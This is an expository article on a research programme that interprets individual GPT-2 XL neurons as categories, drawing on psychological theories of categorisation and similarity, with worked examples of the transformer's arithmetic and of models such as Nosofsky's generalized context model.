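# Explaining neural network representations by analogy with human categorisation

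## What the programme studies and where it came from

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current language models are neural networks, which turn text into numbers and then repeatedly multiply and add those numbers. Training on large amounts of text sets the multipliers without programmers choosing each one, so even the engineers who build a model don't initially know what its separate parts do. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainability, try to find out.

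One research programme in this field draws on the psychology of categorisation, the study of how people sort things into kinds. In *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), Pichat, Campoli and colleagues propose applying its concepts to the single artificial neuron, the smallest calculating unit of a network. They treat each neuron as representing a category. The strength of the neuron's response to a word measures how far the word belongs to that category, and the angle between the numerical representations of two words measures how alike the words are. This lets the group ask the same questions about a network that psychologists ask about people, and describe a neuron in terms people already understand. They call the borrowed concepts heuristic, meaning aids to thought, and warn against anthropomorphism, but their own vocabulary is sometimes anthropomorphic. They write of "thought categories" and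 "synthetic cognition" where an engineer would write of activations and weights.

The paper by Pichat and colleagues has ten authors, all of whom give the company Neocognition as an affiliation. The Paris institute that lists the paper among its publications describes Michael Pichat as a lecturer in psychology and the founder of Neocognition.

Pichat's group calls its field the neuropsychology of artificial intelligence, by which it means psychology at the level of the neuron. The name can mislead, because clinical neuropsychologists study people with brain damage and infer what a region does from what a patient can no longer do. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) still defines the approach as using concepts from cognitive psychology as "heuristic landmarks" for interpreting a network.

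A more familiar way to do psychology on a language model is to give it tests, such as a personality questionnaire or a puzzle on which people make predictable mistakes, and score its answers. Such a test describes how the whole system responds to a prompt but does not show which parts produced the answer. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the group's work from studies of outputs, among which it counts research on cognitive and cultural biases. The group starts from recorded activations of single neurons and does not need the model's answers. The group hopes that this approach will help to prevent biased or invented answers and bring models closer to human reasoning, but those are properties of outputs, which are far removed from the activity of a single neuron.

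### From a token to a neuron's activation

The experiments use GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages and released in 2019. The model has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is small and old by current standards. Pichat and colleagues chose it because it is complex enough to be interesting but simpler than GPT-4, and because OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) supplied data on the model's neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with 25 attention heads and 6,400 neurons, and between layers it represents every piece of text as a list of 1,600 numbers.

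GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it stores an embedding: a vector, here a list of 1,600 numbers, that stands for the token inside the model. To this it adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text. The sum starts the residual stream, the running vector for that position, to which every layer adds its own contribution. In the notation of *NEAT* (2025), a paper on linking concepts to neurons, the vector for position $i$ after layer $l$ is

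$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l$$

where $A_i^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $F_i^l$ that of its neurons.

Attention moves information between positions. Each head computes new weights for each text. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) defines the weight $A_{ij}$ as how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, that is, how large a share of the information at $j$ goes into the update at $i$. In a text that contains "river bank", a head can carry something about "river" into the vector for "bank". In early layers the weights often concentrate on neighbouring positions. Even in the first layer, then, a neuron receives a word already mixed with some of its surroundings, so the same token can produce different activations in different texts.

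Before computing the neurons' activations, the model applies layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the 1,600 numbers at a position, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each result by a learned gain, and adds a learned shift. This keeps the numbers in a steady range however much earlier layers have added.

The neurons belong to the part of the layer called the feed-forward layer or multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its calculation, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives as a single formula, has two steps. From a normalised vector $\mathbf{x}$ the layer first computes the activations $\mathbf{a}$ of all its neurons, and from these its contribution $\mathbf{m}$ to the residual stream:

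$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{GELU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = V\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ hold the incoming and outgoing weights, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are learned constants called biases, and GELU is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. One neuron corresponds to one row of $W$, one entry of $\mathbf{b}$ and one column of $V$. Written out for a single neuron with incoming weights $w_1, \dots, w_{1600}$ and bias $b$, the activation is

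$$a = \mathrm{GELU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{1600} w_j x_j + b\Big), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For large positive $z$, this probability is close to 1, so GELU returns nearly $z$. For large negative $z$, both the probability and GELU's output are close to 0. For moderately negative $z$, the output dips slightly below zero, so a neuron's activation can be a small negative number.

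An example with three numbers in place of 1,600 shows the whole calculation. Take a normalised vector $\mathbf{x} = (1.4, -0.9, -0.5)$ and a neuron with weights $(1, -0.5, 0.7)$ and bias $-0.5$. The weighted sum is

$$1 \times 1.4 + (-0.5) \times (-0.9) + 0.7 \times (-0.5) = 1.4 + 0.45 - 0.35 = 1.5$$

The bias lowers it to 1.0, and since $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$, the activation is about 0.84. Another token might have the same three numbers in a different order, $(-0.9, 1.4, -0.5)$. Its weighted sum is $-1.95$, the bias lowers this to $-2.45$, and the activation is about $-0.02$, which is effectively zero. In the group's terms, the first token belongs to the neuron's category and the second does not.

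The neuron then multiplies its activation by its 1,600 outgoing weights (its column of $V$) and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron has 1,600 incoming and 1,600 outgoing weights, so the 6,400 neurons in a layer have about 20 million parameters. The neurons in all 48 layers together account for roughly two thirds of the model's parameters.

It follows that no wire runs from a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next. The earlier neuron adds something to the residual stream, the next layer's attention heads add more, and the later neuron takes a weighted sum of the total. One can still compute how strongly the first would push the second if nothing else intervened. If $u_j$ are the outgoing weights of the earlier neuron, $w_j$ the incoming weights of the later one and $g_j$ the gains of the layer normalisation before it, the connection strength is

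$$c = \sum_{j} u_j\, g_j\, w_j$$

The group takes its connection weights from OpenAI's published lists, which use this definition. It calls the earlier neurons with strong connections to a later one its precursors. The formula describes one direct route among several from an earlier neuron to a later one. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which differs from token to token, and whatever the attention heads do in between.

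The other quantity on which the programme depends is cosine similarity, its measure of how alike two tokens are. For two vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ it is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so $(1.4, -0.9, -0.5)$ and its double $(2.8, -1.8, -1.0)$ have a cosine of 1. The two token vectors in the example above have a cosine of about $-0.75$. Pichat and colleagues compute the cosine on GPT-2 XL's own embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before any layer has added to them, and check the results against three other embedding models.

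### The essay of July 2024

The programme began with a seven-page essay, *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Pichat, 2024). Pichat asks what kind of cognitive activity a neuron's arithmetic amounts to, and argues from the form of the neuron's equation alone, without data. He cautions that a layer performs mathematical operations on the embedding and does not see a token or reason about it. He offers his account as an interpretation of those operations.

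Pichat interprets each number in the incoming vector as a measure of how far the token possesses some characteristic. The characteristic may be grammatical, semantic or positional, which he calls "human-like", or one for which people have no concept, which he calls "alien-like". Each weight sets how much a characteristic counts for this neuron, and Pichat compares this to selective attention, the human capacity to concentrate on some features of a scene and disregard others. The neuron multiplies each characteristic by its weight and adds up the products, and the sum is a new, more abstract characteristic. He calls this last step the making of a category. Layer after layer, the network redescribes each token in terms of characteristics that serve its task better.

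This explanation of multiplication and addition is easy to follow, but it is imprecise in places. The essay grades the importance that a weight confers from "none" to "total", which leaves out negative weights. Later that year, *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2024) returned to the comparison with attention and classed negative weights with those near zero, as inhibition or filtering. But unlike a weight near zero, which makes a characteristic irrelevant, a large negative weight gives it a strong effect with the sign reversed. In the worked example, the negative weight raised the sum by 0.45 because the number it multiplied was also negative.

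There is also a problem with how Pichat interprets the sum. He likens it to union in fuzzy logic, where things can partly belong to a set, but then describes a high result as the simultaneous, intense possession of all the characteristics combined, which sounds more like intersection. A weighted sum is neither. One large term can make up for the absence of the others, as in the example, where the first number alone contributed 1.4 of the 1.5.

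A third mismatch is that the essay assumes each layer receives exactly the new characteristics that the previous layer produced. That holds for a simple stack of neuron layers, but in GPT-2 XL the outgoing weights reduce 6,400 activations to 1,600 numbers and add them to a vector that already carries the input and the results of earlier layers. The connection strengths that the group used in its later experiments partly correct this, since they trace what one neuron contributes to another through the shared vector.

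To explain what this combining is for, Pichat draws on Gérard Vergnaud, a French psychologist who studied how children learn mathematics. Vergnaud held that much knowledge exists first as a way of acting. A child who adds three marbles to a heap of five by counting on from five, without recounting the heap, relies on something true about quantities that she may be unable to put into words. Vergnaud called the categories that guide such action concepts-in-action, and the rules a person holds true about how they combine theorems-in-action. Pichat maps concepts-in-action onto the dimensions of a layer's vectors and theorems-in-action onto a neuron's weight vector. The mapping fits trained networks in that they hold no stated definitions and their weights survive training because they help with prediction. It also carries over the idea of a goal. The child wants to know how many marbles there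 are, and the closest equivalent in the network is the measure of error that its engineers chose to minimise.

The essay also draws on Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist and a founder of enactivism, the view that a living thing brings forth a world of its own by acting, rather than copying the features of a ready-made world into its head. Pichat applies this to networks, whose categories depend on their architecture, their training data and the mathematical operations their designers chose. He therefore holds that a network constructs its categories rather than discovering them. *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) develops the same constructivism, which is at odds with realist accounts of knowledge, and treats a network's connection weights as the regularities it constructs. A practical consequence throughout the programme is that, if neurons construct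 their categories, there is no reason to expect these to match any human word. Tokens that look like a jumble are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against the claim that a neuron carries a category.

Pichat closes by listing what he has left aside, including activation functions such as GELU and attention heads.

### The papers that followed

The experimental papers fill some of those gaps. In the November 2024 study, Pichat and colleagues write that the activation function sharpens the contrast between what belongs to a category and what does not, and that attention heads add information about how the tokens in a text relate to one another. In *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) define a neuron's category in part by its extension, the set of tokens that activate the neuron strongly enough. They ask how a later neuron separates some of those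 tokens from the rest, much as a picture editor cuts a figure out of its background.

The word "attention" has three meanings in these papers. It can refer to the transformer's attention heads, whose weights change with every text, or to a neuron's incoming weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, also use it for the possibility that different ranges of one neuron's activation correspond to different groups of tokens.

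| Date | Paper | Question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Pichat, *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* | What kind of cognitive activity does a neuron's arithmetic amount to? |
| October 2024 | Pichat and colleagues, *Neuropsychology of AI* | Do tokens that activate a neuron about equally also have similar embeddings? |
| November 2024 | Pichat and colleagues, *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* | Does the relation between activation and similarity change as activation rises? |
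| December 2024 | Pichat and colleagues, *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* | Which elements of a neuron's weighted sum shape its category? |
| February 2025 | Pichat and colleagues, *The Process of Categorical Clipping* | Which part of an earlier neuron's category does a later neuron take up? |
| March 2025 | Pichat and colleagues, *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* | How do the categories of one layer give rise to those of the next? |
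| March 2025 | Pichat and colleagues, *Intra-neuronal attention within language models* | Do separate ranges of activation pick out separate groups of tokens? |
| April 2025 | Pichat and colleagues, *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* | Why does a single neuron respond to tokens that seem unrelated? |

The group posted these papers as preprints, which do not require peer review. The experiments also cover less of the model than the titles suggest. For simplicity, the studies of October and December 2024 cover only the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, numbered 0 and 1, and *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* follows the step from layer 0 to layer 1. These two layers hold 12,800 of the model's 307,200 neurons, about 4 per cent. They are also unusual. Pichat and colleagues cite research in which early layers respond more to the forms of words, and deeper layers to syntax and meaning.

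## Categories and similarity in human thought

Psychologists disagree about how people decide that a thing belongs to a category. Some hold that people apply a definition. Others think people compare the thing with a typical member of the category, or with particular members they remember. Still others think people draw on what they know about why such things go together. Pichat's group takes concepts from all of these accounts, although the accounts conflict, especially over similarity. They differ on whether we call something a bird because it resembles other birds or because of something else that the resemblance is only a sign of.

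### Definitions and family resemblance

In the oldest account, which Pichat and colleagues trace to Plato and Aristotle, every category has a definition, a list of properties that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient. For example, a figure is a triangle if and only if it is closed and has three straight sides. Logicians call the defining properties the category's intension and the set of its members its extension. On this classical view, nothing can partly belong to a category, and all members are equally good examples of it.

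This account fits triangles better than it fits furniture. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that the things we call by one word need not all have a property in common. They may be linked by overlapping similarities, as relatives are when some share a nose and others a chin, and he called this family resemblance. For example, if letters stand for properties, the members of a category might be AB, BC, CD and DE. Each member shares a property with at least one other, but no property is common to all four.

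In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They chose 20 members of each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), ranging from very typical examples, such as chair, to very poor ones, such as telephone. Each of 400 students was given the names of six items, one per category, and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added those that students had listed for one item but overlooked for another that plainly had them.

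Rosch and Mervis then weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights, so an item with three attributes, shared by 15, 8 and 2 items, would score 25. Other students had already rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Rosch and Mervis ranked the items by score and by rating, and the two orders closely matched. The rank correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 means identical orders.

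In four categories, only one attribute belonged to all 20 members, and in two, none did. The shared attribute was often useless as a definition. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread. Typical members were much more alike. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only 2. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a common core, even when they cannot name it, because the examples that come to mind first do have one.

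These are correlations among words people have used all their lives, so they can't show that shared attributes make an item seem typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore also taught people artificial categories of letter strings. There too, the strings that shared the most letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people identified them faster and rated them as more typical.

Category boundaries are also often unclear. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged whether the first item in each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, belonged to the second, and they repeated the task in a second session. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't. On cases in between, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. If they had been applying a fixed definition, their own answers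 should have stayed the same.

Prototype theory holds that people categorise things, such as chairs or vegetables, by comparing them with a prototype, the most representative member of the category. The prototype can be a real member or an average that the mind has constructed. Pichat and colleagues illustrate how the theory handles family resemblance. If the prototype has properties 1, 2, 3 and 4, an object with 1, 2, 5 and 6 can belong to the category, and so can an object with 3, 4, 7 and 8, although the two objects share none of these properties. Rosch and Mervis, however, said that they were describing how categories are structured, not how the mind processes them. Their results show which members seem typical but don't establish what people store in memory.

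### Remembered examples

Two experimental findings supported prototype theory. In a common experiment, people learn to sort distorted versions of a pattern, such as an arrangement of dots, without ever seeing the original. When they later see the original, they classify it about as quickly and accurately as the versions they trained on. After several days, they have also forgotten more about the trained versions than about the original. Both results appear to show that people store an average of the versions and remember it for longer than they remember particular cases.

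Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store only particular cases, called exemplars. A new object reminds people of similar exemplars, and they tend to assign it to the category with the greater share of the total similarity. On this account, people classify an unseen original well because it resembles many stored exemplars of its own category and few of any other. As memories fade, items seem more similar and become easier to confuse. This reduces accuracy more for trained patterns than for new ones, because a trained pattern loses some of the advantage of matching its own stored copy. In one of their worked examples, raising the similarity of mismatched features from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers predicted accuracy from 91 to 63 per cent on a trained pattern, but only from 91 to 69 per cent on a new one.

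Their theory multiplies the evidence from features such as colour, shape and size, whereas prototype theories usually add it. Each matching feature contributes a factor of 1 and each mismatch a factor between 0 and 1, so one serious mismatch can make the overall similarity low however many other features match. Medin and Schaffer give the example of mannequins, which resemble people in many ways but which nobody classes as people. Multiplication also makes one very similar remembered example count for more than several moderately similar ones.

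The second of their four experiments set the two kinds of theory against each other. Thirty-two volunteers learned to sort nine cards that showed geometric figures. The figures varied in colour, form, size and number, with two possible values each, so a string of four digits describes every card:

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
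| 0111 | |

In category A, the value 1 is more common than 0 on every dimension, so the category's prototype is 1111. The cards 1110 and 1010 differ only in form, where 1110 matches the prototype and 1010 doesn't. A theory that adds up evidence therefore has to predict that 1110 is at least as easy to learn as 1010, however much importance people attach to each dimension.

The exemplar theory predicts the reverse, that people will classify 1010 correctly more often than 1110. Two cards differ from 1010 in a single feature, 1110 and 1011, and both are in category A. Three cards differ from 1110 in a single feature, one in category A (1010) and two in category B (1100 and 0110). If each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, the summed similarities for 1010 are 1.65 to category A and 0.30 to category B, which gives an 85 per cent chance of a correct answer. For 1110 the sums are 1.57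 and 0.64, which give a 71 per cent chance.

While learning, the volunteers made an average of 4.9 errors on card 1110 and 3.3 on card 1010, a statistically significant difference in the direction that the exemplar theory predicts. Their ratings of the two cards in the later test differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Thirteen of the 32 volunteers never got through the whole set without a mistake, but they also found 1110 harder.

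This is evidence against models that store an average for each category and add up how well an item's features match it. It's less clear how far it applies to everyday categories such as furniture and fruit. Participants saw the same nine cards up to 16 times, so memorising individual cards helped them, and people don't usually encounter categories that way. At least 30 studies have used this arrangement of nine items, so much of the laboratory evidence for exemplar models comes from one small design.

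### Attention in the generalized context model

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended Medin and Schaffer's theory to features that vary continuously, such as size or brightness. His generalized context model represents every object as a point in a space whose dimensions are the features people notice, and predicts a person's choice in three steps.

The first is the distance between the new object $i$ and a remembered exemplar $j$:

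$$d_{ij} = \Big(\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik} - x_{jk}|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

$x_{ik}$ is the position of object $i$ on dimension $k$, and the weight $w_k$ is the share of attention the person gives to that dimension. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The exponent $r$ sets the kind of distance. With $r = 1$, the differences on separate dimensions add up, which suits features that people can easily tell apart, such as size and shape. With $r = 2$, the distance is the straight line between the points, which suits features that people perceive as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour.

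Next, the model turns distance into similarity, which falls off exponentially:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

Identical objects have a similarity of 1, and each unit of distance reduces similarity by the same proportion. The constant $c$ is the person's sensitivity. When it is high, only near-identical exemplars matter.

Finally, the choice rule gives the probability that the person puts object $i$ in category $A$:

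$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{b_A \sum_{j \in A} s_{ij}}{\sum_{K} b_K \sum_{j \in K} s_{ij}}$$

The numerator adds up the object's similarity to every remembered member of $A$, and the denominator does the same for all the categories $K$ the person is choosing between. The terms $b$ allow for a bias towards one answer. With $r = 1$, the similarity is a product of one factor per dimension, so Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule is a special case.

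Suppose someone has learned to tell two kinds of shell apart by size and darkness, each on a scale from 1 to 5. She remembers two small, pale shells of kind A, at (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two large, dark shells of kind B, at (4, 4) and (5, 5). She then finds a shell at (2, 4), which is small like the As and dark like the Bs. The table gives the distances and similarities for $r = 1$, $c = 1$ and no bias, first with a weight of 0.8 on size and 0.2 on darkness, then with the weights swapped.

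| Remembered shell | Distance, mostly size | Similarity | Distance, mostly darkness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| A (2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| B (4, 4) | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B (5, 5) | 2.6 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.25 |

When she attends mostly to size, the new shell's summed similarity is 0.92 to kind A and 0.28 to kind B, so she calls it an A with a probability of 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.28), or about 77 per cent. When she attends mostly to darkness, the sums are swapped and the probability drops to about 23 per cent. If she attends equally to both, it is 50 per cent. The probability changes only because her attention does, since the shell and her memories are the same in each case.

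Attention weights would explain little if researchers could set them to whatever values fitted the data. Nosofsky therefore constrained them with a separate task. He had people learn to identify semicircles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them, and used their confusions to work out where the figures lay in the space. He then tested whether the same layout could account for how the same people sorted the figures into categories under several different rules. It could when he let the weights change with the rule, and the weights mostly shifted towards the dimension that was useful for that rule.

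The model also gives a measure of typicality. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky explored whether an item seems more typical of a category when its total similarity to the stored members is higher. An item that shares many attributes with the other members will usually have a high total, so the model can explain Rosch and Mervis's finding without a stored prototype.

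### Categories made for a purpose

In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1983) pointed out that research had kept to familiar categories such as birds and fruit, while people constantly make up others to suit a goal. Someone fleeing a house fire needs the category of things to save, which might include the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These have few attributes in common, and the dog is far more like a wild animal than like the stereo. Barsalou asked whether some members of such categories are better examples than others, as is the case with fruit.

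Barsalou compared nine common categories with nine ad hoc ones, such as "things that can float" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". Twenty students named the first four members they thought of for each category. Their 80 answers included an average of about 20 different items for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one, as one would expect if people have lists of fruit stored in memory but not lists of things that float. Barsalou then chose six items from each category, some named by many students and some by only one, and gave them to 24 other students. Twelve rated how typical each item was, and the other twelve ranked the items by typicality.

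The students agreed about typicality as much for the ad hoc categories as for the common ones. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for ad hoc categories and 0.50 for common ones, and the difference was not significant. For rankings, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.57. So people can agree on a category's best examples even when the category is new and its members have little in common.

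Several of these categories also had good definitions. A thing either has a smell or doesn't, yet people rated some things as better examples of "things that have a smell" than others. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported in the same year that people also rate some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others. Degrees of typicality therefore can't show that a category lacks a definition, though psychologists had often thought they did.

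Barsalou still explained the gradient by similarity, but he thought people first settle what the category is for, then compare each item with what that purpose requires. In 1985 he reported that the most typical members of a goal-based category are those that best serve its goal, and that resemblance to other members predicts little about typicality. For example, the best food to eat on a diet has hardly any calories, while the average diet food has more. He cautioned that the 1983 experiments covered only a handful of categories and could show only that some ad hoc categories behave this way.

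Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who also helped develop the exemplar theory, argued in 1985 that background knowledge, which they called theories, holds categories together. If a guest jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, we conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness explains what he did. Jumping into pools is not on anyone's list of the features of drunkenness, and we don't compare him with other drunk people we remember jumping into pools. As Pichat and colleagues summarise the view, we put a thing in the category that best explains it.

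The developmental psychologist Frank Keil found evidence of this in children. He told them about a raccoon that doctors had operated on until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children mostly said it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. The older children seemed to believe that an animal's kind depends on something surgery doesn't change. Murphy and Medin's account explains such cases well, but unlike Nosofsky's model it has no equations, so it's hard to use it to predict how often people will make a given choice.

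### Whether similarity can ground a category

Prototype and exemplar theories both explain category membership by similarity, so both depend on similarity having a definite value of its own. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that it has none, because calling two things similar is uninformative until one specifies in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker might group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Without a purpose in mind, the question of which two bags are most alike has no answer. Counting shared properties does not help, because any two things share as many as one cares to invent. Murphy and Medin noted that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001, and so on.

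Nosofsky's formula gives no measure of similarity until someone has chosen the dimensions and their weights, and in the shell example, changing the weights was enough to change a shell's classification from A to B. Goodman's followers can therefore say that the weights explain the classification and that "similar" is a name for the result.

The psychologist Amos Tversky accepted that people judge similarity consistently enough to study, but showed in 1977 that it does not behave like distance. Distance is the same in both directions, yet people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. They also preferred statements that compared the less prominent country with the more prominent one. Their judgements also depended on which other countries were on offer. When people had to say which of three countries was most like Austria, more chose Sweden than Hungary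 if the third country was Poland, but more chose Hungary than Sweden if it was Norway. Including Poland drew attention to the political blocs of the time, while including Norway drew attention to geography.

Tversky's own model counts features in place of measuring distance. As Barsalou summarises it, two things become more similar as they share more properties and less similar as each has more that the other lacks. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of $a$ and $b$, then

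$$s(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A)$$

where $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, and the constants $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the shared features, those that only $a$ has and those that only $b$ has. The asymmetry arises when $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, when people pay more attention to the thing they are asked about than to the thing they compare it with. Suppose a person knows 4 features of North Korea and 10 of China, 3 of which are the same, and that $f$ simply counts them. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the similarity of North Korea to China is $3 - 0.5 - 0.7 = 1.8$. The similarity of China to North Korea is $3 - 3.5 - 0.1 = -0.6$.

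These findings are a problem for the view that similarity is distance in a space, but they don't show that categories depend on something other than similarity. Tversky used his own model of similarity to explain typicality. Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from the prominence of individual items, and that a model can keep symmetrical distances if it adds a bias for each item. The Austrian example is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the respects in which people compare things can change within a single task. That supports Goodman, though the change was orderly and Tversky could predict it.

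The American psychologist Lance Rips produced the most direct challenge in 1989, with a case in which judgements of similarity and category membership conflicted. He asked people to consider a round object about three inches across, midway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. Some people said which of the two the object was more similar to, and others said which it was more likely to be. They usually answered that it was more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza. People judging what the object was used their knowledge of how much each category can vary, since quarters are made in one size but a cook can make a pizza as small as he likes.

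Pichat and colleagues cite Rips for the idea that the relation between similarity and category membership is non-monotonic, so a rise in one need not bring a rise in the other. Rips's experiment supports this when people know little about an object except its size. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found that judgements of similarity and category differed when people had to think aloud, but not reliably when they simply answered. When the description added that the object was silver-coloured, category judgements followed similarity again. The difference therefore depends on people reasoning about their answer and having no other features to go by.

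### The replies in defence of similarity

Robert Goldstone, a psychologist at Indiana University, replied to these objections in 1994, and Pichat and colleagues summarise his case. Critics who call similarity too unstable to support categories assume without argument that categories are stable. Experiments show that similarity varies less than the critics say. Even a superficial resemblance is useful, because it can lead people to deeper properties that they later use to form a better category. Categories that don't rest on similarity are poor at supporting generalisation.

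His first two points answer Goodman as far as psychology is concerned. Goodman was right that logic alone doesn't fix the respects in which two things are alike. But people's eyes detect only some properties, and people usually have a task in hand, so in practice the respects are far from arbitrary. For example, people don't compare plums with lawnmowers by whether they weigh less than 10,000 kilograms. The point about deeper properties also partly answers Murphy and Medin. Keil's youngest children judged by appearance, and the older ones had probably learned about insides partly by studying animals that looked alike.

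Similarity-based categories are more useful because they support generalisation. Someone who learns that a thing is a bird can infer a good deal about what it eats and how it breeds, but someone who learns that it is among the things to save from a fire can infer almost nothing else about it. To argue this is also to accept that some categories are not based on similarity, and Barsalou had shown that people form these easily and agree about their best members.

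Jean-Pierre Thibaut (spelled "Thibault" in the group's papers) argued in 1997 that categorising is itself a form of similarity judgement. Each category's defining traits specify the respects in which things are compared, whereas ordinary comparison leaves them open. He also denied that these criteria must be valid independently of the people who use them. This fully answers Goodman's objection, because the category supplies the missing respects. But if the category determines which respects count, similarity in those respects can't explain where the category came from. Thibaut could also say that the three-inch object resembles pizzas in the relevant respect, being a size a pizza could have. But then every judgement of membership would count as a judgement of similarity, and no experiment could distinguish the two.

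James Hampton, a British psychologist, drew attention in the same year to how people actually categorise, rather than how they logically should. Their judgements shift with resemblances, often visual ones, that are strictly irrelevant to category membership. People who can't define a category can still easily name its typical members or say how much two members differ. This is strong evidence against the classical account, and it suggests that similarity influences category judgements even where a rule is available. But it doesn't answer Rips's objection, since his experiment shows that other knowledge can also influence these judgements, and can overrule similarity when the two conflict.

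Pichat and colleagues argue that those who reject similarity share two mistakes. The realist mistake is to suppose that the world comes already divided into categories that people ought to match. The rationalist mistake is to suppose that people ought to follow a logic that everyone finds self-evident. This criticism applies to those who object that similarity leads people to wrong or illogical categories. It doesn't apply to Rips's experiment, which compared two kinds of judgement about the same object and didn't depend on any assumption about what the object really was or how people ought to reason.

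## Treating a neuron's activation as membership of a category

Pichat's group uses a neuron's activation to measure category membership, which makes membership a matter of degree. The group needs this measure to ask whether similarity explains membership in a neural network.

### The definition

The idea that membership has degrees comes from fuzzy logic, which the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. In ordinary set theory, a man either belongs to the set of tall men or doesn't. In a fuzzy set he has a degree of membership $\mu$ between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.3 if he is 1.75 metres tall and 0.9 if he is 1.90. To get an ordinary set back, one chooses a threshold $\alpha$ and keeps everything whose membership reaches it. Logicians call the result an α-cut:

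$$A_\alpha = \{x : \mu_A(x) \ge \alpha\}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the set of tall men includes the man of 1.90 metres and excludes the other.

In their study of December 2024, Pichat and colleagues put the activation in the place of $\mu$, and define the category's extension as the tokens whose activation is positive and above a threshold. Since a token's activation changes with the surrounding text, they use its average. If token $t$ occurs $m$ times in the sample texts, and $a_n(t, c_k)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at the occurrence in context $c_k$, the average is

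$$\bar{a}_n(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_n(t, c_k)$$

They rank the tokens by this average and keep the top 100, which they call the neuron's core tokens.

Keeping the top 100 tokens, unlike applying a threshold, gives every category the same size. A neuron that responded to a single token would still get 99 other core tokens, and one that responded equally to a thousand would lose 900 of them. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the core tokens are the top 0.2 per cent. Pichat and colleagues chose 100 to capture more of the variety in a neuron's responses than OpenAI had with a few of the strongest examples.

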